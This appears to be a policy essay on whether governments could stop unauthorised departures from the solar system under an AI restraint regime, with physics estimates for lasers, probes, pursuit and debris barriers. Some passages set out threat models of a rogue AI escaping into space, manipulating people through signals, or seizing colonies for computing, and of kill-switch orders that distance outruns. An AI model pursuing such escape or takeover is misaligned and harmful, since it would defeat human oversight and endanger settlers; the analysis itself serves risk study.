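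Forethought proposes that an enforcing AI, the nightwatchman, travel with every ship. The proposal depends on stopping ships that try to leave without one.

Stone points out that a later, faster ship could overtake settlers who had slipped away. If they left for Proxima at 0.1c, enforcers travelling at 0.2c could set off up to 21 years later and still arrive first.

### War between galaxies

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that war between mature civilisations strongly favours the defender, which would make conquest pointless. Rob Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, explained the argument in a video recorded in March 2026. The scenario is two neighbouring galaxies, about 2.5 million light-years apart, whose inhabitants use the energy of every star and have nothing useful left to invent.

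One of the attackers' three main weapons is a laser powered by a whole star. Its beam would arrive without warning, but the attackers would see a target where it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. They could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random.

Projectiles moving at nearly the speed of light could steer towards such habitats, but the defenders might have up to 250,000 years' warning, and deflecting a projectile takes much less energy than launching it. An invasion fleet would have to brake, which would make it visible for thousands of years, and then fight far from any supplies. Millidge concludes that defenders could survive if they spread out among billions of moving habitats, watched the surrounding space and kept hidden weapons for a counterattack.

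An unsigned critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts the conclusion but lists nine objections, mostly to the physics. The most serious is that a laser beam would spread too much. By the spot formula, infrared light from a mirror 1,000 km wide would cover a circle about 29 million km in radius after crossing 2.5 million light-years, whereas Millidge assumed a spot of a few hundred kilometres. The critique says that to produce a spot that small, the mirror would have to be 10^14 to 10^15 m wide. That looks like a mistake, since the formula gives about 10^11 m, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Even so, this is about 100,000 times the width Millidge assumed.

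The critique also rejects Millidge's suggestion that defenders could shelter behind a black hole, because the black hole's gravity would focus the light instead of blocking it. Its argument about projectiles is less convincing. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10^20 joules, but launching the projectile at 0.9c would take about a million times as much.

A broader objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides. Even if equal opponents cannot conquer each other, a strong civilisation might still conquer a weak one.

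This doesn't settle what would happen between Earth and a young colony four light-years away, because the advantage Millidge describes depends on enormous distances and a civilisation that has prepared for attack. Wiblin stresses that humanity is nothing like that today, with nearly everything it has on one planet in a predictable orbit. A new colony would be even more concentrated, with perhaps one base and a few ships. Millidge himself expects attack and defence to be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies.

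Attackers on Earth would also have to aim their weapons by predicting a target's position about four years ahead from observations about four years old, a total gap of about eight years rather than five million. A habitat that changed its speed by 1 m/s could still be 270,000 km from its expected position by the time the beam arrived, but a base on a planet would be easier to find.

The main difficulty would be hitting the base hard enough. At that distance, the beam from the 10 km laser array considered for war within the solar system would spread over a circle about 4,900 km in radius and deliver about a thousandth of a watt per square metre. An array 1,000 km wide would need 10 TW, half of humanity's power use, just to match the brightness of sunlight on Earth.

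A projectile would be more practical. One weighing a tonne and arriving at 0.1c would probably destroy a small base, and a young colony might have no defence against it. But it would arrive 47 years after the violation began. If the colony's industry grew by 10% a year, it would be about 85 times as large by then, even without help from a superintelligence. The projectile might therefore fail even if it could have destroyed the colony Earth first observed.

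### Distance as protection

The same delays would give Earth time to prepare for a probe launched by a rogue AI at Proxima. If the probe travelled at a fraction β of the speed of light, light from the launch would reach Earth d/β − d years before the probe did, where d is the distance in light-years. At 0.2c that is 17 years of warning, at 0.9c it is less than six months, and at 0.99c it is 16 days. Earth would have this warning only if someone was watching and recognised the launch. A hostile signal would give no warning, because it would arrive as soon as any evidence that it had been sent.

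Matthew Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that distance could protect some settlements even from AI. He is responding partly to the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks some risks, including AI that pursues its own goals, are "almost completely correlated" across planets, so a disaster on one would probably spread to the rest. Rendall replies that a signal can do harm only if somebody receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to escape such dangers, and might refuse contact with others. Only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

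Earth could apply the same idea to itself. Enforcers who could do nothing about computers at Proxima could still forbid anyone on Earth to run software that came from there, and could inspect the large receivers needed to pick up faint signals. Rendall admits that some signals would still get through. Totalitarian governments in the twentieth century could not stop people from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tempting people to listen.

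A physical attack does not need anyone's cooperation. A commenter on Rendall's essay pointed out that an automated killer probe would be much easier to send between stars than a human colony, so an AI that wanted to destroy settlers could go after them. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to do so. The commenter answered that an AI intent on turning every available resource into computers would have a reason to take the settlements too.

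An AI might also use its isolation to grow stronger. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes how a hostile AI that escaped into space could seize resources there and build weapons such as a large laser. The institutions in charge of friendly AI might meanwhile have no interest in settling space or no mandate to do it. A restraint regime makes this worry more serious, because Earth would have kept its own AI weak while the colony's AI grew stronger for decades.

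Stone sorts disasters by how far they can spread. An asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war would affect only one planet, and even an enormous flare from a star would leave distant colonies untouched. Self-replicating probes and superintelligence could spread across the galaxy. Neither technology exists, but he guesses that there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence with the resources of more than one star system could destroy a galactic civilisation, and a 75% chance that self-replicating probes could.

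For disasters that can spread, more colonies mean more chances for someone to start one. If each colony has a chance p of starting one in any century, the chance that at least one of N colonies does so within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If each colony has a 0.1% chance per century of causing a galactic disaster, a single colony has a 1% chance of causing one within a thousand years, and a hundred colonies have a 63% chance between them. Stone concludes that such a disaster would become almost inevitable and that governments should ban interstellar travel until they know how to prevent one.

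His conclusion assumes that the risk never falls to nearly zero and that nobody could contain the disaster. One commenter on Stone's essay argued that people could defend themselves against self-replicating probes, which would remove one of the two main ways a disaster could spread. Another suggested that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could put some settlements permanently out of reach. Neither possibility would help Earth much against a rogue AI at Proxima, which would be close enough to reach Earth and might have decades to prepare.

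## Whether departures from the solar system could be controlled

Because Earth could do so little about a rogue colony at Proxima Centauri, a lasting restraint regime would need departure control, stopping unauthorised spacecraft from leaving the solar system. No government does this today. Five NASA probes are on their way out of the solar system: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons. Their computers are far too weak to run a dangerous AI, and none of the probes can stop at another star. A dangerous ship would have to carry enough to build an industry on arrival, so the difficulty of policing departures depends on how large such a ship must be.

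### The energy of a fast departure

A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) has about 4.5 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity uses in nine months. One gram at 0.2c has about 2 × 10^12 joules, about as much electricity as 50 American homes use in a year.

The large ship would be hard to hide. If its engines took ten years to reach 0.1c, they would put an average of 1.4 TW into its motion, about 7% of humanity's power use. If they also gave off a tenth of that power as heat, a survey like WISE could detect the ship out to nearly 40 AU. The ship would pass that distance after about four months, and WISE took six months to scan the sky, so enforcers would need a faster survey. They would probably have years of warning anyway, because the builders would first have to collect the fuel. Project Daedalus, for example, planned to extract its fuel from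 Jupiter's atmosphere.

The one-gram probe needs little energy but has to receive it very quickly. In the Breakthrough Starshot design, a laser pushes a reflective sail a few metres wide. By the spot formula, an infrared beam from an array 1 km wide stays narrower than a 4 m sail for about 1.6 million km, four times the distance to the Moon. To bring a probe of mass m to speed v within a distance L, the laser needs a power of

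P = mcv²/(4L)

where c is the speed of light. For one gram at 0.2c, that is about 160 GW for about a minute. A wider array keeps the beam narrow for longer, so an array ten times as wide needs a tenth of the power. A hidden site with only 100 MW would need an array about 1,600 km wide.

A survey that takes six months to scan the sky would almost certainly miss a one-minute launch, but the laser array used for the launch would be there for years beforehand. Licensing launchers would therefore work better than looking for probes. The licenses would have to cover any large laser that governments build to deflect asteroids, because the 10 km array proposed for that purpose has four times the power it would need to accelerate one gram to 0.2c.

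A coilgun, which accelerates its payload with a row of magnets, would be even harder to hide. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) proposes coilguns as one way to launch probes to other galaxies. Even if a probe could withstand 100,000 times Earth's gravity, a coilgun would need a barrel 450,000 km long to accelerate it to a tenth of the speed of light.

### The smallest probe that could found an industry

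Unlike Starshot's probes, a probe that founds an industry has to stop, find raw materials and build copies of itself or the factories it needs. Engineers call it a von Neumann probe, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out the theory of machines that copy themselves.

Armstrong and Sandberg set the upper limit at 500 tonnes, the mass of the self-copying part of a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. The probe would have taken 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) puts early designs, including Freitas's, at hundreds to thousands of tonnes, and notes that engineers would still have to develop mining and manufacturing methods general enough to make many kinds of parts.

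Armstrong and Sandberg think a probe could be far smaller, and their model probe weighs 30 grams. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task. An acorn can weigh one gram, and it uses sunlight to build a tree that makes more acorns. Data would add almost no mass. Researchers have already stored information in DNA at 6 × 10^20 bits per gram, so a terabyte, enough for the weights of a frontier model, would weigh about a hundredth of a microgram. Most of the 30 grams would therefore be available for robot arms and tools.

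The acorn is a weak guide because it grows in soil, with air, water and microbes already there, and it makes wood instead of computer chips. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that an asteroid is a harsher place. They suggest that the machine could crawl like a centipede and extract minerals as roots do, with lasers and chemical instruments to help, but they don't design one.

A probe also needs fuel to brake, and in their calculation this fuel often weighs much more than the machine. With a fusion rocket, stopping 30 grams takes a starting mass of 20 kg at 0.5c and about 14 tonnes at 0.8c. The next table applies their fusion figures to a slower probe at 0.1c, which needs a starting mass of 3.3 tonnes for each tonne it stops. The middle row is based on the lunar industry modelled by Metzger and colleagues, with one ship carrying all the cargo that Earth would have sent over 20 years.

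| Design | Mass that has to arrive | Mass at 0.1c, with braking fuel | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's probe | 500 tonnes | 1,640 tonnes | 15 months of humanity's energy use |
| Metzger and colleagues' smallest lunar industry | 12 tonnes | 39 tonnes | 11 days |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's model | 30 grams | 100 grams | 2 seconds |

Estimates of the mass that has to arrive differ by a factor of 17 million. The 12-tonne industry relied on operators on Earth, so near another star it would need AI able to run everything alone. The 100-gram probe would need a fusion rocket lighter than an apple, and nobody has built a fusion rocket of any size. Fission cannot replace fusion at that scale, because a few grams of uranium-235 cannot sustain a chain reaction in any arrangement, and a bare sphere needs about 50 kg. A magnetic sail might slow a probe without fuel by pushing against the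 galaxy's magnetic field.

Dust could also destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe survives an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 0.1c, a grain a tenth of a millimetre across carries that much energy, and 100 grams of machinery would probably not survive the impact. But someone who could build one such probe could send hundreds, and only one would need to arrive.

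*On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (2019) considers microscopic machines that collect gas as they fly and multiply inside interstellar clouds. Interstellar gas is nearly all hydrogen and helium, which are poor building materials. Such a swarm would give off light as it ran into the gas, so astronomers might notice it, but only after it had spread.

As long as the smallest payload that could start an industry weighs tonnes, enforcers can concentrate on a few large ships and launchers. If it falls to kilograms or grams, they would have to control every powerful laser in the solar system, and perhaps also research into tiny factories. A ban on the most capable AI would probably slow that research.

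### Slipping away slowly

Leaving the solar system slowly requires neither a giant laser nor a fusion engine. A ship in low Earth orbit can leave by adding about 8.8 km/s. With methane engines, that takes a starting mass of about 11 tonnes for every tonne that leaves. From a circular orbit in the Kuiper belt at 40 AU, the extra speed needed is about 2 km/s. At 50,000 AU, it is about 55 m/s, the speed of a fast train.

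That last distance lies in the Oort cloud, a shell of icy bodies that astronomers infer from the paths of comets but have never observed directly. It may begin 2,000 to 5,000 AU from the Sun and extend as far as 100,000 AU, more than a third of the way to Proxima Centauri. Estimates of its population range from hundreds of billions to trillions. If a trillion bodies lie within 50,000 AU, neighbours are about 8 AU apart on average, and a ship as fast as New Horizons could travel between them in under three years. Settlers who could live on ice and nuclear power might spread outwards for thousands of years without making a launch that looked like a departure.

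People who only want to finish a forbidden AI model do not have to reach another star. Light takes more than nine months to cross 50,000 AU, so a shut-off order sent to a device at that distance would arrive too late in both the weeks and the months scenarios. In the weeks scenario, orders would arrive too late beyond about 1,800 AU, just short of the Oort cloud. A sensible border would therefore lie well inside the distance at which the Sun's gravity stops dominating.

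Patrolling a border around the solar system would be very hard. A sphere with a radius of 50 AU has an area of about 31,000 square AU. A satellite as sensitive as WISE could detect a craft giving off 100 MW of heat within about 1 AU, so it would take about 10,000 satellites to cover the sphere. Detecting a craft giving off 1 MW would take about a million.

Slow ships would give Earth time to switch off their AI chips through a device on board. At New Horizons' speed, a ship needs about 600 years to travel 1,800 AU, and Earth could use the device at any point along the way if the crew did not tamper with it. Installing the device on every ship before it leaves port would take much less effort than watching the border, but would miss ships that settlers built in secret.

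### Chasing a ship that has left

Suppose a ship leaves at speed v and a faster one sets off after it at speed w, a time T later. The pursuer catches up after

vT/(w − v)

If a ship travelling at 14 km/s has a ten-year head start, a pursuer at 30 km/s catches it in just under nine years, about 55 AU from the Sun. If a ship travelling at 0.1c has a one-year head start, a pursuer at 0.2c catches it in one year and a pursuer at 0.11c in ten.

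The pursuers must also know where to look. Once its engines stop, a ship that gives off 100 MW of heat is visible to JWST only out to about 40 AU, a distance it covers in a little over two days at 0.1c. If it then changes its speed by 10 m/s, within a year it will be more than 300,000 km from where the pursuers expect it. They could search for its heat again as they drew near, but they would need a good telescope on board.

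Destroying a ship is much easier than boarding it, because the attackers don't need to match its speed. One gram that hits at a relative speed of 0.1c releases as much energy as about 100 tonnes of TNT. Reiss and Feng (2025) stress in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that ships close to the speed of light are vulnerable to destruction. Enforcers could exploit this only if they already had craft ahead of the fleeing ship, since anything launched afterwards would have to catch up.

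A laser can hit a ship that has already left, but its beam weakens with distance. A ship travelling at 0.1c passes 5 AU in about seven hours, and there the beam from a 10 km array is still 2,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. After six days the ship is 100 AU away and the beam is about five times as bright, which many ships could survive. Governments would therefore have hours, or a few days at most, to decide whether to kill the people aboard.

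### Could debris close the way out?

Enforcers might instead block the way off Earth. Nearly 15,000 tonnes of artificial objects circle the planet. Collisions between them create fragments that can cause more collisions, and a runaway chain is called Kessler syndrome. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, Fin Moorhouse asks whether debris could accidentally or deliberately be made so thick that nobody could launch through it.

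He concludes that an accidental cascade could make the most useful orbits very expensive to use but would fall far short of stopping launches, because a rocket crosses low orbit in about ten minutes while a satellite spends years there. By his estimate, making launches impractical would take about 500 times as much debris as making it impractical to keep a satellite in low orbit for a year.

Somebody could deliberately make orbital debris much worse by releasing sand or ball bearings in sizes chosen to do the most damage. If a rocket hits n dangerous pieces on average, its chance of getting through is e^(−n). At an average of seven pieces, about one launch in 1,100 succeeds, so determined launchers would need about 760 attempts for an even chance of getting one rocket through. At 15 pieces, they would need more than 2 million. Roughly doubling the debris would therefore turn a leaky barrier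 into a nearly complete one. Moorhouse still thinks such a barrier would fail outside the worst cases, because stronger shields could protect rockets without adding too much weight, and other states would probably stop the builder before enough material was in place.

A barrier of orbital debris would need replenishing. Forethought notes that debris below 300 km falls back within days or weeks, though above 600 km it stays up for many years. The barrier would also destroy the satellites that watch for rogue projects, and it would not stop ships that leave from the Moon, Mars or an asteroid.

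A debris barrier might even help a group escape enforcement. Moorhouse worries about a group that leaves Earth first and then scatters debris behind it to delay everyone else. Enforcers who had to break through would lose years of pursuit. Armed satellites would make a more selective barrier, since a climbing rocket is fragile and easy to see, but whoever owned them would decide who could use space at all.

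### How long control could last

If departure control has the same chance p of failing each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)^t. Even a yearly risk of 0.1% leaves about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

| Chance of failure each year | Odds of lasting 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
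| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 0.1% yearly risk could arise in many ways. For example, somebody might try to leave once a decade, with a one in ten chance of escaping the enforcers and then a one in ten chance of founding an industry. If a hundred groups could launch a suitable ship, each would have to keep its yearly risk to about one in 100,000 for the total to stay at 0.1%. Having many groups able to launch is probably the greatest threat to a long-lasting regime, since their number is likely to grow while the smallest useful ship shrinks.

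The formula assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 45%, whereas a constant risk equal to the average of the two would give a chance of less than 1%. Each century without a failure would also be evidence that the risk was low.

Japan tried to control departures on a smaller scale. In 1635 the shogun's government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death, and limited the size of the ships that lords could build. The ban lasted until 1866, though it began to weaken after American warships arrived in 1853. If such a rule fails about once every 231 years, it has roughly a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. In 1863, while the ban was still in force, five young men from the Chōshū domain left secretly to study in Britain. One of them, Itō Hirobumi, later became Japan's first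 prime minister.

An AI restraint regime that needed only a few decades to make AI safe could tolerate a 0.1% yearly risk of failure, but a permanent ban could not. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal calls for enforcement with "100% reliability" in every settled star system. Forethought admits that nobody can achieve this now, though backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties might one day come close.

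### When one escape is final

Stone, who wants governments to ban interstellar travel for now, argues that failing to stop a departure could be irreversible, unlike most failures of law enforcement. The first settlers would found a colony, the colony could send out its own ships, and the expansion would continue without anyone's permission until some colony caused a disaster that spread.

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest how quickly one escape could lead to many more. They expect a civilisation to send probes straight to every destination at once instead of hopping from star to star. They estimate that launching two fusion-powered probes to each of the 762 million galaxies within reach at 0.8c would take as much energy as collectors around the Sun could gather in six hours. Machines would have to dismantle Mercury to build the collectors, which Armstrong and Sandberg estimate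 would take 31 years if each batch of collectors powered the mining for the next. Even if these figures are very optimistic, a colony with its own star would have far more energy than it needed to spread.

Once a colony existed at another star, software could reach it much faster than ships could. Nobody can send a model by laser to Proxima Centauri today, because there is no receiver there and no computer to run it. Once a colony there had both, any rogue project on Earth with a strong enough transmitter could send its software there in 4.24 years. Departure control would then have to cover transmissions as well as ships.

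Stone does not think the launch has to be the point of no return, because a faster mission could overtake the first settlers, who would probably not hurry to move on, and invite them to join a common system of government. He dislikes relying on this, partly because an established colony might be easy to defend. He also doubts his own premise that some disasters could destroy a galactic civilisation, and puts the chance that such disasters are possible at 20% to 70%.

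One reader objected that superintelligent AI would exist long before anyone settled another star, and would already govern everything people did in space. Stone replied that an interstellar mission might come first, because less capable AI could speed up technology enough to make one possible. A restraint regime makes his reply more plausible, since it would hold back superintelligence while rockets and lasers kept improving.

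The economist Robin Hanson arrives at a similar ban by considering the rulers' point of view. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he notes that human organisations have kept growing in size and scope, and he expects a strong world government within a few centuries. People would use it to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Artificial life would make managing these more urgent, because it could evolve much faster than humans.

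Independent colonies would undermine these policies. A colony that allowed unlimited population growth or fierce competition could outgrow the worlds that had restrained themselves, and its independence would lower the status of the central rulers. Colonies would be hard to control because they could not wait years for approval of each decision, and giving distant colonists an equal vote would slow government for everyone. A single lasting failure of control could cancel out all the successes, and failure becomes more likely as colonies multiply, spread out and acquire better technology. Hanson concludes that the authorities may ban colonies beyond some manageable distance.

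He presents this as a likely future conflict, not as a policy to adopt. He adds that aliens may have imposed such a ban on themselves, but there is no evidence for this. His argument depends on a strong world government, which does not exist. An AI restraint regime would give governments a narrower reason for the same ban, and they might agree on it more easily than on controlling population or values.

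A blog conversation, *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, would forbid even settlements within the solar system until a world government could manage them. One speaker fears that competition forces everyone to give up whatever doesn't help them compete, and that the speed of light will make this impossible to stop once people have scattered. The other replies that large organisations stay healthy only when they face outside competition.

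### The case against closing the border

Controlling departures would concentrate power even if the officers in charge cared only about AI. They would have to inspect every large ship, license every powerful laser and search for hidden shipyards, and they could use the same access to keep dissidents from leaving. A commenter on Hanson's essay pointed out that North Korea has the world's strictest limits on emigration and that thousands still escaped each year. After North Korea sealed its border during the pandemic, only 63 defectors reached South Korea in 2021, compared with more than 2,900 in 2009. The decline shows that harsher control can work, but that it has to be as harsh as sealing a border.

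Ćirković objects that the reasons for keeping people out of space would also justify rigid and repressive control of humanity's future on Earth. This objection applies less to a ban on only unlicensed computing than to a general ban on leaving, but officers could hardly tell from outside whether a departing ship would be used to build a farm or a data centre. Crawford, who studied interplanetary war with Baxter, prefers to spread power out, starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency and moving towards a federation in which planets govern themselves. A federation would make abuse harder, but any member with a veto could block the response to an escape.

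Stagnation is a slower danger. A civilisation confined to one star has fewer places to try different ways of living, and nobody outside to compete with it or help it recover. It would also give up almost all the energy and matter within reach, since the Milky Way alone has some 250 billion stars. A temporary ban would give up far less. As the universe expands, about one galaxy in five billion moves out of reach each year, so a delay of 1,000 years would lose roughly one in five million. But a temporary ban could become permanent, because the people running it would also decide when it was safe to end.

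Governments could avoid some of this by allowing only machines to leave, without people or advanced AI, to collect resources and send them home. Enforcers would have to be sure that the machines could never build better computers than the ones they left with, which is difficult to guarantee for anything able to mine and manufacture. Licensing colonists who promised to keep a fixed set of rules would raise the same problem, and would also require their descendants to live by rules that nobody nearby could change.

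Every power able to launch a ship would have to agree to departure controls, and current law favors freedom to leave. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes space free for all states to explore and use. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, though it allows restrictions that protect national security or public order. MIRI's draft agreement lets a state withdraw after twelve months' notice. Even a brief withdrawal could defeat departure controls, because a state would need only enough time to launch a ship.

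The states that could launch first would have the least reason to sign a ban on departures. A country that expected to lead in space might see the ban as an attempt by its rivals to catch up, while weaker countries might suspect the leaders of reserving the stars for themselves. If one power refused, the others would have to choose between attacking its launchers and sending their own ships to avoid losing the race. Few states can launch anything large now, and none can reach another star. An agreement is easier to reach before the first starship is ready, while no state would have to give up a journey it could already make.
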